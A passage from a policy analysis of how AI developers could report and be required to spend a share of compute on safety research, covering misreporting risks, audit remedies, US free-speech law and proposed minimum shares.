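| Changing the total | Assigns 20 units of capabilities research to an affiliate that the report doesn't cover | 4 of 40 units |

The methods also work together. If the company relabelled 2 units and left 20 out of the total, it could report 15 percent.

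Only false reporting requires a lie. Relabelling might reflect an honest disagreement about the mixed projects, and a badly written rule might allow the company to leave out its affiliate. A company that shifts effort can report accurately, because it did use 6 units for something called safety research. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming for it.

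### Work that is hard to classify

One way to decide whether work counts as safety investment is to ask whether the company would have done it anyway. This test gives awkward results for some of the most common kinds of safety work.

Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, because a model that ignores its users is hard to control. It also makes the model much easier to sell. A company with no interest in safety would still do most of this training, so the test would exclude the training, even though the models would be more dangerous without it.

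Securing a model's weights stops criminals from stealing the model and removing its safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable trade secret, so any sensible company would pay for some security anyway. Only the extra cost of defending against, say, a foreign intelligence service might count as safety investment, and to calculate it the company would have to guess how much it would otherwise have spent.

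When a company starts an interpretability project, it may not know whether the work will mainly help safety or capabilities. Suppose a team uses 1 unit of compute to study how a model stores information and discovers that part of the training process is wasted. If the discovery cuts the compute needed for the company's other research by 5 percent, from 50 units to 47.5, it frees 2.5 times what the project used. The team set out to make models easier to understand, but the largest immediate effect was faster capabilities research. The project would count as safety work under a rule based on purpose, but not under one based on effects.

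### What the safetywashing study measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same overlap in test results. They examined whether common safety benchmarks would let a company present improvements in capabilities as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into a single capabilities score, using a statistical method that finds the mixture of tests on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the order was identical, and a negative correlation means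 more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
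| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as approving a loan | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer that the user wants | −66.8% |

The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table were at least as strongly correlated with capability as a typical ability test. MT-Bench scores also rose with training compute, so a company could have reported better "alignment" after simply training a larger model.

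Small choices of method greatly changed how strongly a metric correlated with accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a general knowledge test, calibration scores from one standard formula had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while scores from another had only a 20.1 percent correlation. Ren and colleagues also criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric. That part had a 76.8 percent correlation with capabilities, and the benchmark's creators had included it mainly for comparison.

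The study covered models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so it is now mostly of historical interest as a guide to particular benchmarks. It measured test scores rather than budgets, so it doesn't show how much safety spending companies have mislabelled. A team could do valuable work and still report its progress with a poor benchmark. But the study also found that plausible arguments did not reliably predict which benchmarks would be separate from capabilities. An auditor who classifies the projects in a spending report from short descriptions may have the same difficulty.

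In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers this overlap using a model of a developer that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among rules that give safety a constant share, the developer loses little by committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. If Gan is right, the classification of mixed work affects whether a fixed share is a good policy, as well as whether the reported figure is accurate.

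### How insurers stretched the definition of quality

US health insurers owe their customers rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on care and on improving its quality. When government officials examined insurers' reports, they found that some counted only the direct costs of quality improvement, such as pay for the staff who did the work, while others added office space, marketing, lobbying and their parent companies' overheads (Federal Register, 2022). Some also included the cost of calculating and reporting their quality spending.

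Officials also found "bonuses" to doctors and hospitals that depended on the insurer's own ratio falling too low rather than on the quality of care. Some went to parent companies that provided no care at all. In some cases the payments raised an insurer's reported claims by 30 to 40 percent, according to Davenport's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*. Insurers had to report bonuses only as a total for each state and market, which made the bad ones hard to notice.

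Officials responded by limiting quality spending to costs "directly related" to quality improvement. If an employee spends half the week on this work, the insurer can now count half of their pay and benefits, but none of the office rent. The reporting requirements had generally applied since 2011, so this part of the definition took 11 years to settle, although officials had already disallowed some of the worst claims. Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA* describes a stricter approach for plans in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. If a plan cannot separate its overheads from its quality spending, the state should disallow the whole amount. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to keep good records of mixed work.

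For a few years, until a court struck down the option in 2021, insurers could claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums as quality spending instead of reporting what they actually spent. Insurers can't inflate a fixed allowance, but regulators learn nothing from it about what an insurer does.

The Federal Register refers to "some" insurers, so this is better evidence of how companies stretch a definition than of how many do it.

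### How much research Chinese firms relabelled

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much Chinese firms relabelled other spending as research. From 2008, firms could cut their corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent if they spent enough of their revenue on research and met other conditions. The threshold was 6 percent of revenue for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large ones.

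Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold for their own size, and firms did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. This shows that firms responded to the tax cut, but they could have done so by doing more research rather than relabelling other spending.

Chinese accounting rules treat research as an administrative expense, like office equipment and business travel. At each threshold, firms' other administrative expenses suddenly dropped, which is evidence that firms relabelled some of them as research. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled.

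The drop could have other explanations. Some firms may really have moved money from administration to research, or begun counting research they had previously missed. But relabelling probably explains much of it, since tax officials and company executives also described it as the most likely form of manipulation. The special audit that firms had to pass to get the lower rate did not prevent relabelling.

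Firms do not seem to have manipulated their sales, the denominator of this ratio. Tax officials had invoices from the firms' business partners, and managers had their own reasons to report high sales. Cloud companies' and chip suppliers' bills provide a similar outside record of an AI developer's total compute, but nobody outside the company has a record of how it splits that compute between research and customers. The denominator should therefore be harder to manipulate when safety compute is reported as a share of total compute than as a share of research compute.

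The 24.2 percent estimate should not be applied directly to AI. A developer would not usually receive a large tax cut for reporting more safety research, so it would have less reason to exaggerate. But it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research than to tell research from office equipment.

### How charities hid their fundraising costs

Donors and rating agencies often judge a charity by its programme ratio, the share of its spending that goes to its mission. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) gives the example of a charity that spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. The charity then hires a telemarketing firm, which raises $25,000, keeps $18,750 as its fee and passes on $6,250. The charity spends all of that $6,250 on programmes.

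If the charity reports the fee as a fundraising cost, as it should, its programme ratio is 58 percent. If it records only the $6,250 it received, the fee is left out of its total spending and the ratio rises to 69 percent. If it records the fee but classifies half of it as programme spending, the ratio is 66 percent. The charity can raise its ratio by omitting the fee or relabelling part of it, without changing its programmes.

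Keating and colleagues checked how often this happened by comparing charities' tax forms with reports that telemarketers had filed with state governments. In 16 percent of cases, the charity reported no fundraising costs, and in another 20 percent it appeared to report too little. Smaller charities and those with less accounting expertise were more likely to leave out the fees, so the researchers attributed much of the problem to a lack of skill.

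Other evidence suggests that the problem was widespread. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* found that 37 percent of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* describes a project that examined tax forms from nearly 127,000 nonprofits and attributed the problems to misunderstood rules, weak accounting systems and incentives to report badly. But some managers probably misreport on purpose. The University of Texas at Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) reports on research by Eric Chan and Xinyu Zhang that links inflated programme ratios to managers' pay.

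Frontier developers can afford good accountants, but they have little experience sorting compute by purpose, so many of their early mistakes would probably be honest too.

### What each remedy would catch

VCAD, the proposal for audited compute reports, would count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, so the invented developer could not move its 2 mixed units to the safety line. This rule would prevent the easiest kind of relabelling, but the company and its auditor could still disagree about whether a project improves capabilities, and the improvement might appear only after the report. The rule also would not prevent shifted effort, since repeating tests that a model always passes does not improve capabilities and could still be counted as safety work.

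VCAD's random sample of about 30 projects would help expose both relabelling and pointless tests. If 2 of the 6 units on the safety line were relabelled, about 10 of the 30 projects would be relabelled on average. If the company had spent those 2 units on pointless tests, outside researchers could see that too. However, the company would write the project descriptions, and a phrase like "making models follow instructions more reliably" could describe safety work or product development. Someone independent would need to read the code behind at least a few of the projects.

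A company could also mislead its auditors about the compute they see, or hide some compute from them, as Lifland warns. The study of charities suggests that comparing the company's report with records made by others could partly address this. For a developer, these records would include bills from cloud companies and the accounts of its affiliates.

Legal liability works best against false reporting, because prosecutors can point to records that contradict the report. It is weaker where nobody has clearly lied. Dean and Larsen note that misclassification and the use of outside compute can distort a report without explicit deception. They recommend that companies state that they are doing neither. A company that would have stayed silent about its affiliate would then have to either disclose it or sign a false statement.

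Fixed definitions are the main protection against changes to the total. When a company changes what the report covers, it should recalculate the previous year's figure on the new basis. If the invented developer moved 20 units to an affiliate, it would report 10 percent for both years, and readers would see that nothing had improved.

Measures of results are the best check on shifted effort, because the compute figures are accurate and an auditor would find no error in them. A developer could report its models' safety test results alongside the compute it used. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how each new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities, which would help readers ignore benchmarks where scores improve whenever models get larger. If safety compute rose by half for two years and no independent test showed any benefit, people would have good reason to ask how the company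 had used it. Good research often fails, so there might be an innocent explanation.

### How large the remaining error could be

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is good enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because it is "not sufficiently robust" to withstand the strong pressure to cheat that a slowdown would put on companies. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure.

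The 6 percent estimate is based on an argument about what stronger auditing would catch, rather than on results from audits of frontier developers. Because Dean and Larsen have doubts about the proposal's details, the estimate is best treated as an informed guess.

How much the 6 percent error matters for safety figures depends on whether it is a share of all compute or of each category. VCAD divides up all of a company's compute, so the most natural interpretation is that up to 6 percent of the total could be in the wrong category. For the invented developer, that is 6 units, which is more than the 4 units it spends on safety research. If the error were instead 6 percent of each category, the safety research figure would be wrong by only about a quarter of a unit.

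An error of 6 percent of all compute would matter less for VCAD's main purpose. Dean and Larsen consider a 15 percent cap on capabilities research. A company that cheated by 6 points would use 21 percent, still far below the 66 percent in their example of a company without a cap. The same audit could therefore be accurate enough to enforce that cap but too imprecise to confirm a small safety share.

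A simple reporting rule would also give companies less incentive to game the figures than a cap would, because exaggerating the safety share earns some good publicity, while evading a cap could put a company ahead of its competitors. The basic method might be adequate for reporting, at least until governments or investors attach larger rewards to the figure.

### Whether a biased figure can still show a trend

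A consistently biased series still shows changes, which is one reply to critics who could argue that relabelling makes disclosure useless, or even harmful if a flattering number reassures people. Suppose the invented developer always relabels 2 units, so that it reports 10 percent when the true share is 6.7 percent. If it then moves 2 units from real safety research to capabilities research, the true share halves to 3.3 percent and the reported share falls to 6.7 percent. Readers would see a cut, but of a third rather than a half.

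The reply fails if the bias changes, and a company that has just cut its safety research has more reason than usual to relabel other work as safety. If the developer made the same cut and relabelled another 2 units, it would report 10 percent in both years. The reply also doesn't help compare companies that exaggerate by different amounts, or decide whether a company has reached a required minimum.

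Bias can also change by accident. If a company uses its own models to classify computing jobs, an upgrade to the classifier could move projects from one category to another. An auditor could check for this by having the new model classify a sample of the previous year's jobs.

Deliberate relabelling is easier to detect when the report also shows spending in the neighbouring categories. In the example where the reported share stays at 10 percent, the line for mixed work would fall from 4 units to 2, much as Chinese firms' other administrative expenses fell when their reported research reached the threshold. The developer could do this only once more before running out of mixed work. After that, it would have to label pure capabilities research as safety research, which an auditor should recognise much more easily.

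## Arguments for and against compulsory disclosure and minimum shares

Relabelling makes a safety figure less accurate, but governments could still be right to require one if it did enough good. In the United States, the requirement would also have to be upheld in court. A law that also set a minimum share would need further justification.

### The argument for compulsion

The case for making developers report their safety investment has five premises:

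1. The resources a developer devotes to safety affect how safe its models are.
2. Outsiders cannot observe those resources.
3. Companies that report voluntarily tend to publish flattering figures or none.
4. Reporting costs little compared with what developers spend.
5. The people who receive the figures will act on them.

Critics of the premise that resources affect safety point out that spending is an input. A developer that learns to run its tests at half the cost will report a lower safety share than a wasteful rival, so efficient safety work may look like neglect. Companies could avoid this by also reporting the work they completed, as California's utilities do. If a developer cut its safety compute from 4 units to 2 but finished the same number of test runs, readers would see that it had become more efficient. This works less well for alignment research, where nobody can count the output.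 But researchers need chips to run experiments, so a large unexplained cut is still worth questioning.

People can also judge a company by its results, such as outside tests and incidents, without seeing its budget. Results matter more than inputs, but they often arrive too late. Severe accidents should be rare, so a company could neglect safety for years before anything went visibly wrong. Outside tests mostly cover models that a company has chosen to release or share, but some of the risk comes from models it uses only internally.

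The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why voluntary reporting might be enough. If buyers assume that a seller that discloses nothing has the worst product, every seller with something better has a reason to disclose it. On this theory, any rival with a higher safety share than Anthropic's 6 percent should have published it, but none appears to have done so. The theory works only if the audience can believe the figure, knows that the company has it, and treats silence as a bad sign. AI developers have no common definition of safety compute, some may never have calculated their share, and those that left their headcount out of the AI Safety Index survey lost very little. A reporting rule would provide the common definition and the audit that voluntary reporting lacks.

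The direct cost of reporting is small, but companies would have to set up new accounts of their compute use. Gan notes that Anthropic, in its registration statement, says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Some of the auditing may happen anyway, because AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The underlying White House accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research, but the same auditors could check how companies divide their compute.

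The weakest premise is that recipients will act on the reports. PG&E's reports did not end its shortfall on replacing power lines, and the mining disclosures that did improve safety listed violations rather than spending. A reporting rule would therefore work better if it obliged someone to respond. For example, a regulator could be required to ask for an explanation whenever a developer's safety share fell by a quarter, and to publish whether it accepted the answer.

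Overall, the argument justifies an annual report from the largest developers, mainly because the report would cost little to produce, but it gives little reason for confidence that publication alone would make them more careful.

### What US courts allow governments to make companies say

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The most lenient test for business disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because it concerned "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyers' services, was reasonably related to preventing deception, and was not unduly burdensome.

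Courts apply stricter tests to rules that don't qualify for this one. For other commercial speech, the government must usually show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't much broader than necessary. For speech that isn't commercial, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

A dispute over conflict minerals shows how a factual report can become an evaluative one. Congress wanted companies to investigate whether tin, gold and other minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC's rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement in 2014 and again in 2015, because it made companies tell consumers that their products were ethically tainted. The duties to investigate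 and to file a report survived. The court also limited *Zauderer*'s lenient test to advertising and labels at the point of sale, so it might not apply that test to a safety report filed with a regulator.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media platforms to tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how many posts they had acted against in each. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies reveal their opinions on contentious issues. The injunction covered the statistics as well as the definitions, so expressing a disclosure as a number does not protect it if the categories are controversial.

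A later case is more encouraging for supporters of a safety figure. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). It refused to block a requirement that large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that requiring companies to report indirect emissions from sources they don't own or control, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violated the First Amendment. At the January hearing, the judges had explored the distinction between standardised factual data and "judgment-driven narrative" (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*).

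The same court is considering a disclosure law written for AI. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and makes it reveal trade secrets, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects to be a preview of challenges to other laws. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law for xAI, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). That decision did not establish that the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

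### How a safety share would fare

A numerical safety share would probably fare much better than a statement about whether a company does enough.

| What a law might require | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Total GPU-hours | A company's own emissions | Probably lawful |
| Safety share under a detailed definition | Own emissions, with some risk from *X Corp.* | More likely lawful than not |
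| Safety work by affiliates and cloud partners that the company doesn't control | Indirect emissions | Doubtful |
| An essay on whether the company's safety investment matches its risks | Climate risk reports | Doubtful |
| "We have not shown that our safety investment is adequate" | Conflict minerals | Probably unlawful |

A requirement to disclose the safety share is more open to challenge than one to disclose total GPU-hours, because people disagree about what counts as safety research. A company could object that the government was forcing it to describe valuable safety work as capabilities research. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving the categories neutral names and defining them by what a computing job does. They could also let the company publish its own explanation and an alternative figure next to the official one.

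The trade secret argument would be weaker against disclosing an annual share than against disclosing a summary of training data, because a single percentage reveals little. These limits apply only to US governments, so the EU's AI Office could still ask for the same number even if xAI won.

### Four proposals and where their numbers come from

A law requiring developers to use at least 10 percent of their research compute for safety would mainly regulate conduct rather than speech, so the First Amendment would be less of an obstacle than it would be to a disclosure law. But supporters of the minimum would have to explain why 10 percent is better than 5 or 20.

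| Proposal | Number | Effect on the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2023 and 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | Safety spending rises from $0.9 billion to $4 billion |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | Safety compute rises from 4 units to 25 |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | At most 15% of compute for capabilities research | Capabilities compute falls from 56 units to 15 |
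| ptd, November 2026 | 25% of compute for safety once models reach a set capability | Safety compute rises to 25 units, or 15 if the total is research compute |

The fall from 56 units assumes that the developer's 6 units of mixed work and all 50 units of other research count as capabilities research.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers made the best-known call for a minimum share in a 2023 paper, and repeated it in *Science* in 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, an amount they called comparable to spending on capabilities. They argued that safety research was far behind, and the 2024 version cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. That gap is a good reason to spend much more, but it doesn't justify one third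 in particular. "Ethical use" is also broad enough to include work with little connection to severe risks. If the invented developer tried to quadruple its safety spending in a year, much of the money might go to higher pay for the same few researchers.

The AI Futures Project offered its 70 and 25 percent minimums as examples, after spending "the better part of a week" on the whole set of proposals. The two minimums leave only 5 percent of compute for everything else, so in practice they also cap capabilities research very strictly. The invented developer has 6 percent of its compute idle, so if the total included idle chips, it would have to use some of them to comply, even if it stopped capabilities research completely. The AI Futures Project expects governments to adjust the minimums as they measure how quickly models improve, which makes the starting numbers less important but requires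 a very capable regulator.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, for example by keeping existential risk below 1 percent per month. A company would then have to spend whatever it took to stay below the limit. But risk assessments are subjective, and a risk of 1 percent a month compounds to about 11 percent a year.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to prepare a more durable policy.

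The effect of a cap depends on how much research slows when it loses compute, which nobody knows precisely. If the pace of research rose with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting capabilities research from 66 to 15 percent of compute would slow it to a little under half its original speed. If the pace depended less on compute, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, capabilities research would still run at 64 percent of its original speed.

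Lifland prefers limits on research compute to delays in large training runs. During a delay, researchers could keep finding better algorithms, which might cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its 25 percent figure on an analogy with nuclear power. Safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, according to ptd, who chose the midpoint. The requirement would begin at 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and rise after that.

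The post compares the Chernobyl disaster, which cost $700 billion, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which caused perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion in damage. At the time of the hack, the best public model scored 169. If danger doubles every 5 points, as ptd assumes, an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would become possible after seven or eight more doublings, at a score of 203 to 208.

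ptd calls the doubling assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and a single hack is a poor starting point for it. The nuclear analogy has another problem. Regulators tell engineers what a reactor must withstand, and the safety cost follows from the design. They don't begin with a quarter of the budget and ask engineers to spend it. ptd's more persuasive point is that a modest commitment with a clear trigger could set a precedent for stronger ones.

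All of these numbers would also need an accounting standard. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in counting costs and compute create loopholes, and they argue that a standard should not discourage companies from reducing risk. A minimum share could discourage them if a company that found a cheaper safeguard had to spend the savings on something less useful to stay above the minimum.

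### Gan's model of who should give up compute

Most proposals for a minimum share do not specify whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. Gan's model addresses that choice for one developer over 18 months, as the developer's AI systems progress from automating coding to outperforming top experts at everything. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

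A regulator tries to minimise the probability of a permanent loss of human control over AI. It can delay any level of capability by at most 12 months. It also has a "service budget", which in the main case limits the value of the services customers lose to 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months.

Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but does not slow research. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing models and postpones better models. It also delays the end of the developer's research, when the freed compute can go to customers.

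In the main case, customers are the cheaper source of safety compute if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after that day. Otherwise, capabilities research is. Research also becomes the cheaper source if it starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should get the compute for its extra safety work by slowing capabilities research. However, that 73 percent includes free users and some internal use, so the research share might be below 64 percent.

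The next table shows the model's outputs when customers provide the extra compute.

| Rule | Safety's share of all compute | Catastrophe probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Gan took the starting probability of 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent. These probabilities are therefore not forecasts. If the model starts from 25 percent instead, the twelve-stage rule lowers the probability to about 14 percent.

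Gan's comparison between rules is more useful than the probabilities. Safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, so a constant minimum share does less good than one that starts high and falls. ptd proposes the opposite, a share that rises with capability. This could still be better if safety research becomes much more productive once researchers have stronger models to study. In Gan's main case, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple over the 18 months to reverse the result.

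The model also assumes that the danger ends when the research does. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same service budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent. The model further assumes that rivals do not respond and that the regulated developer does not try to avoid the rule. A real company would probably take the compute from whichever activity earned it the least, unless the law also protected a share for customers.

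### Whether a minimum becomes a maximum

Since 2014, India has required large companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education, health and the environment. The rule applies to companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, revenue of at least 10 billion or net profit of at least 50 million. At first, companies that spent less only had to explain why, but the government later added penalties.

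Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found in a 2018 paper that the rule led companies that had been spending less than 2 percent to spend more, and large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent to spend less. Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri later also found that the rule crowded out voluntary spending, and suggested that generosity had become less useful as a signal once every large company had to spend.

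Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because companies with unusually high spending one year often spend less the next. Records from before 2014 are also less reliable, since companies did not have to report this spending then. But the evidence is good enough to take the risk seriously for AI, where a developer may also fund safety research partly to stand out from its competitors.

Suppose five developers of equal size devote 1, 2, 3, 7 and 12 percent of their research compute to safety. If a 5 percent minimum led all of them to choose exactly 5 percent, their total safety compute would not change. The three companies below the minimum would increase their share, but the company at 12 percent would cut its safety compute by more than half. If that company had the most capable models, the rule could make everyone less safe.

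A minimum of 25 or 33 percent would avoid this problem if every developer were currently far below it, because no company could cut its share and still comply. But it would give companies a much stronger reason to relabel other research as safety work. A legislature would need to know the current shares before setting a minimum, which is a good reason to require disclosure for a few years first.
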